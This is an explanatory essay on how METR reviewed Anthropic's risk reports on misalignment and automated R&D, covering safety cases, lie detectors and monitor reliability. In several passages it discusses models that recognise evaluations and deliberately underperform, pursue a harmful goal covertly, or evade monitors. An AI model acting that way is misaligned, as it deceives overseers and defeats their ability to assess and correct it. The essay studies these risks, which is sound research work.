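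In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

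Even when both sides accept the conclusion, their reasons for it matter. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe covertly, a 5% chance that such a model is severely misaligned, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.1%. If the next model certainly has the capability and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, twenty times as high. An argument from limited capabilities therefore stops holding as models improve, whereas good evidence about alignment might still apply to later models.

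METR had taken similar positions before. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although it considered several supporting claims weak and relied partly on the model's weeks of use without a major incident.

The clearest gap between a conclusion and its evidence concerned a different danger, that AI might automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. Among other problems, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because there were no public reports of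 the model automating a key field.

An argument that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited still depends partly on the model's hidden beliefs. If a model can't carry out an attack even when it tries, its goals don't matter, but the evaluator has to know that it tried. A model that recognised the test and deliberately did badly would also look incapable. Anthropic acknowledges that its argument is limited because the model may have stronger covert capabilities, and be more aware of evaluations, than the company believes.

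Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors, which correspond to two kinds of safety case. The "weak hope" is only that they will help auditors catch harmful behaviour. In its favour, Cooney and colleagues point out that people ultimately want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. A model might also be unaware that it has a bad goal, in which case even perfect honesty wouldn't reveal it.

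The "strong hope" is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, which current ones don't. Cooney and colleagues argue for this aim by starting from the most dangerous kind of misalignment, in which a model follows one strategy across many conversations without getting caught. Such a model may have to be aware of its goal. An auditor who finds a single harmful action may not be able to tell whether it was a one-off mistake, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a reason to expect more harmful actions.

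A safety case about behaviour is easier to support today, but it covers only situations that resemble the tests or where monitoring works. A safety case about belief could cover more, but nobody knows how to make one. Anthropic and METR seem to mean the same things by "misalignment" and "low risk". They disagree because they give different weights to the same assessments.

The same is true of their disagreement about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had defined the threshold in writing and METR accepted that definition for the review, but they could still disagree about whether the models had reached it.

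### Disagreements that survive a shared definition

*counting arguments in ai safety* comes closest to arguing that disputes about AI risk are definitional. It claims that many disagreements about alignment come down to "differences in projections", meaning different simplified pictures of a complicated system, such as a list of possible goals. People then argue as if they disagreed about the system itself. A commenter called this claim "shocking" and asked for examples, since people plainly do disagree about the facts. The author conceded that the wording was poor and agreed that people disagree about the facts. But the author said they do so through different models, which they sometimes fail to notice, and often lack evidence that would tell the models apart.

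Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, agrees in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. But she thinks the main problem is a lack of concrete evidence about the risk and about what companies do to manage it. The disputes above mostly support her view. In each one, agreeing on a measure removes some confusion but leaves a question about the world that existing evidence doesn't settle.

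The hardest of these questions is how a model will behave in new situations. Researchers who agree on every test score can still disagree about how a model would behave if it had real power and no effective oversight, because nobody can safely test that. They can simulate the situation, but the model may recognise the simulation. Cotra adds that good results on alignment tests are hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

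Another question is how fast capabilities will grow, which determines how long people can argue that risk is low because capabilities are limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Even with access to internal data, METR found that much of the evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve AI systems might suddenly become far more capable.

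People who use the same definitions also disagree about how reliable the safeguards are. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the two versions could therefore reasonably reach different conclusions. Cotra recommends that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, and that companies publish more of theirs. For instance, a company could report which attacks an outside team tried against its monitors and how many got through. A reader who distrusted the company's overall verdict could then estimate how often a model trying to evade the monitors would succeed.
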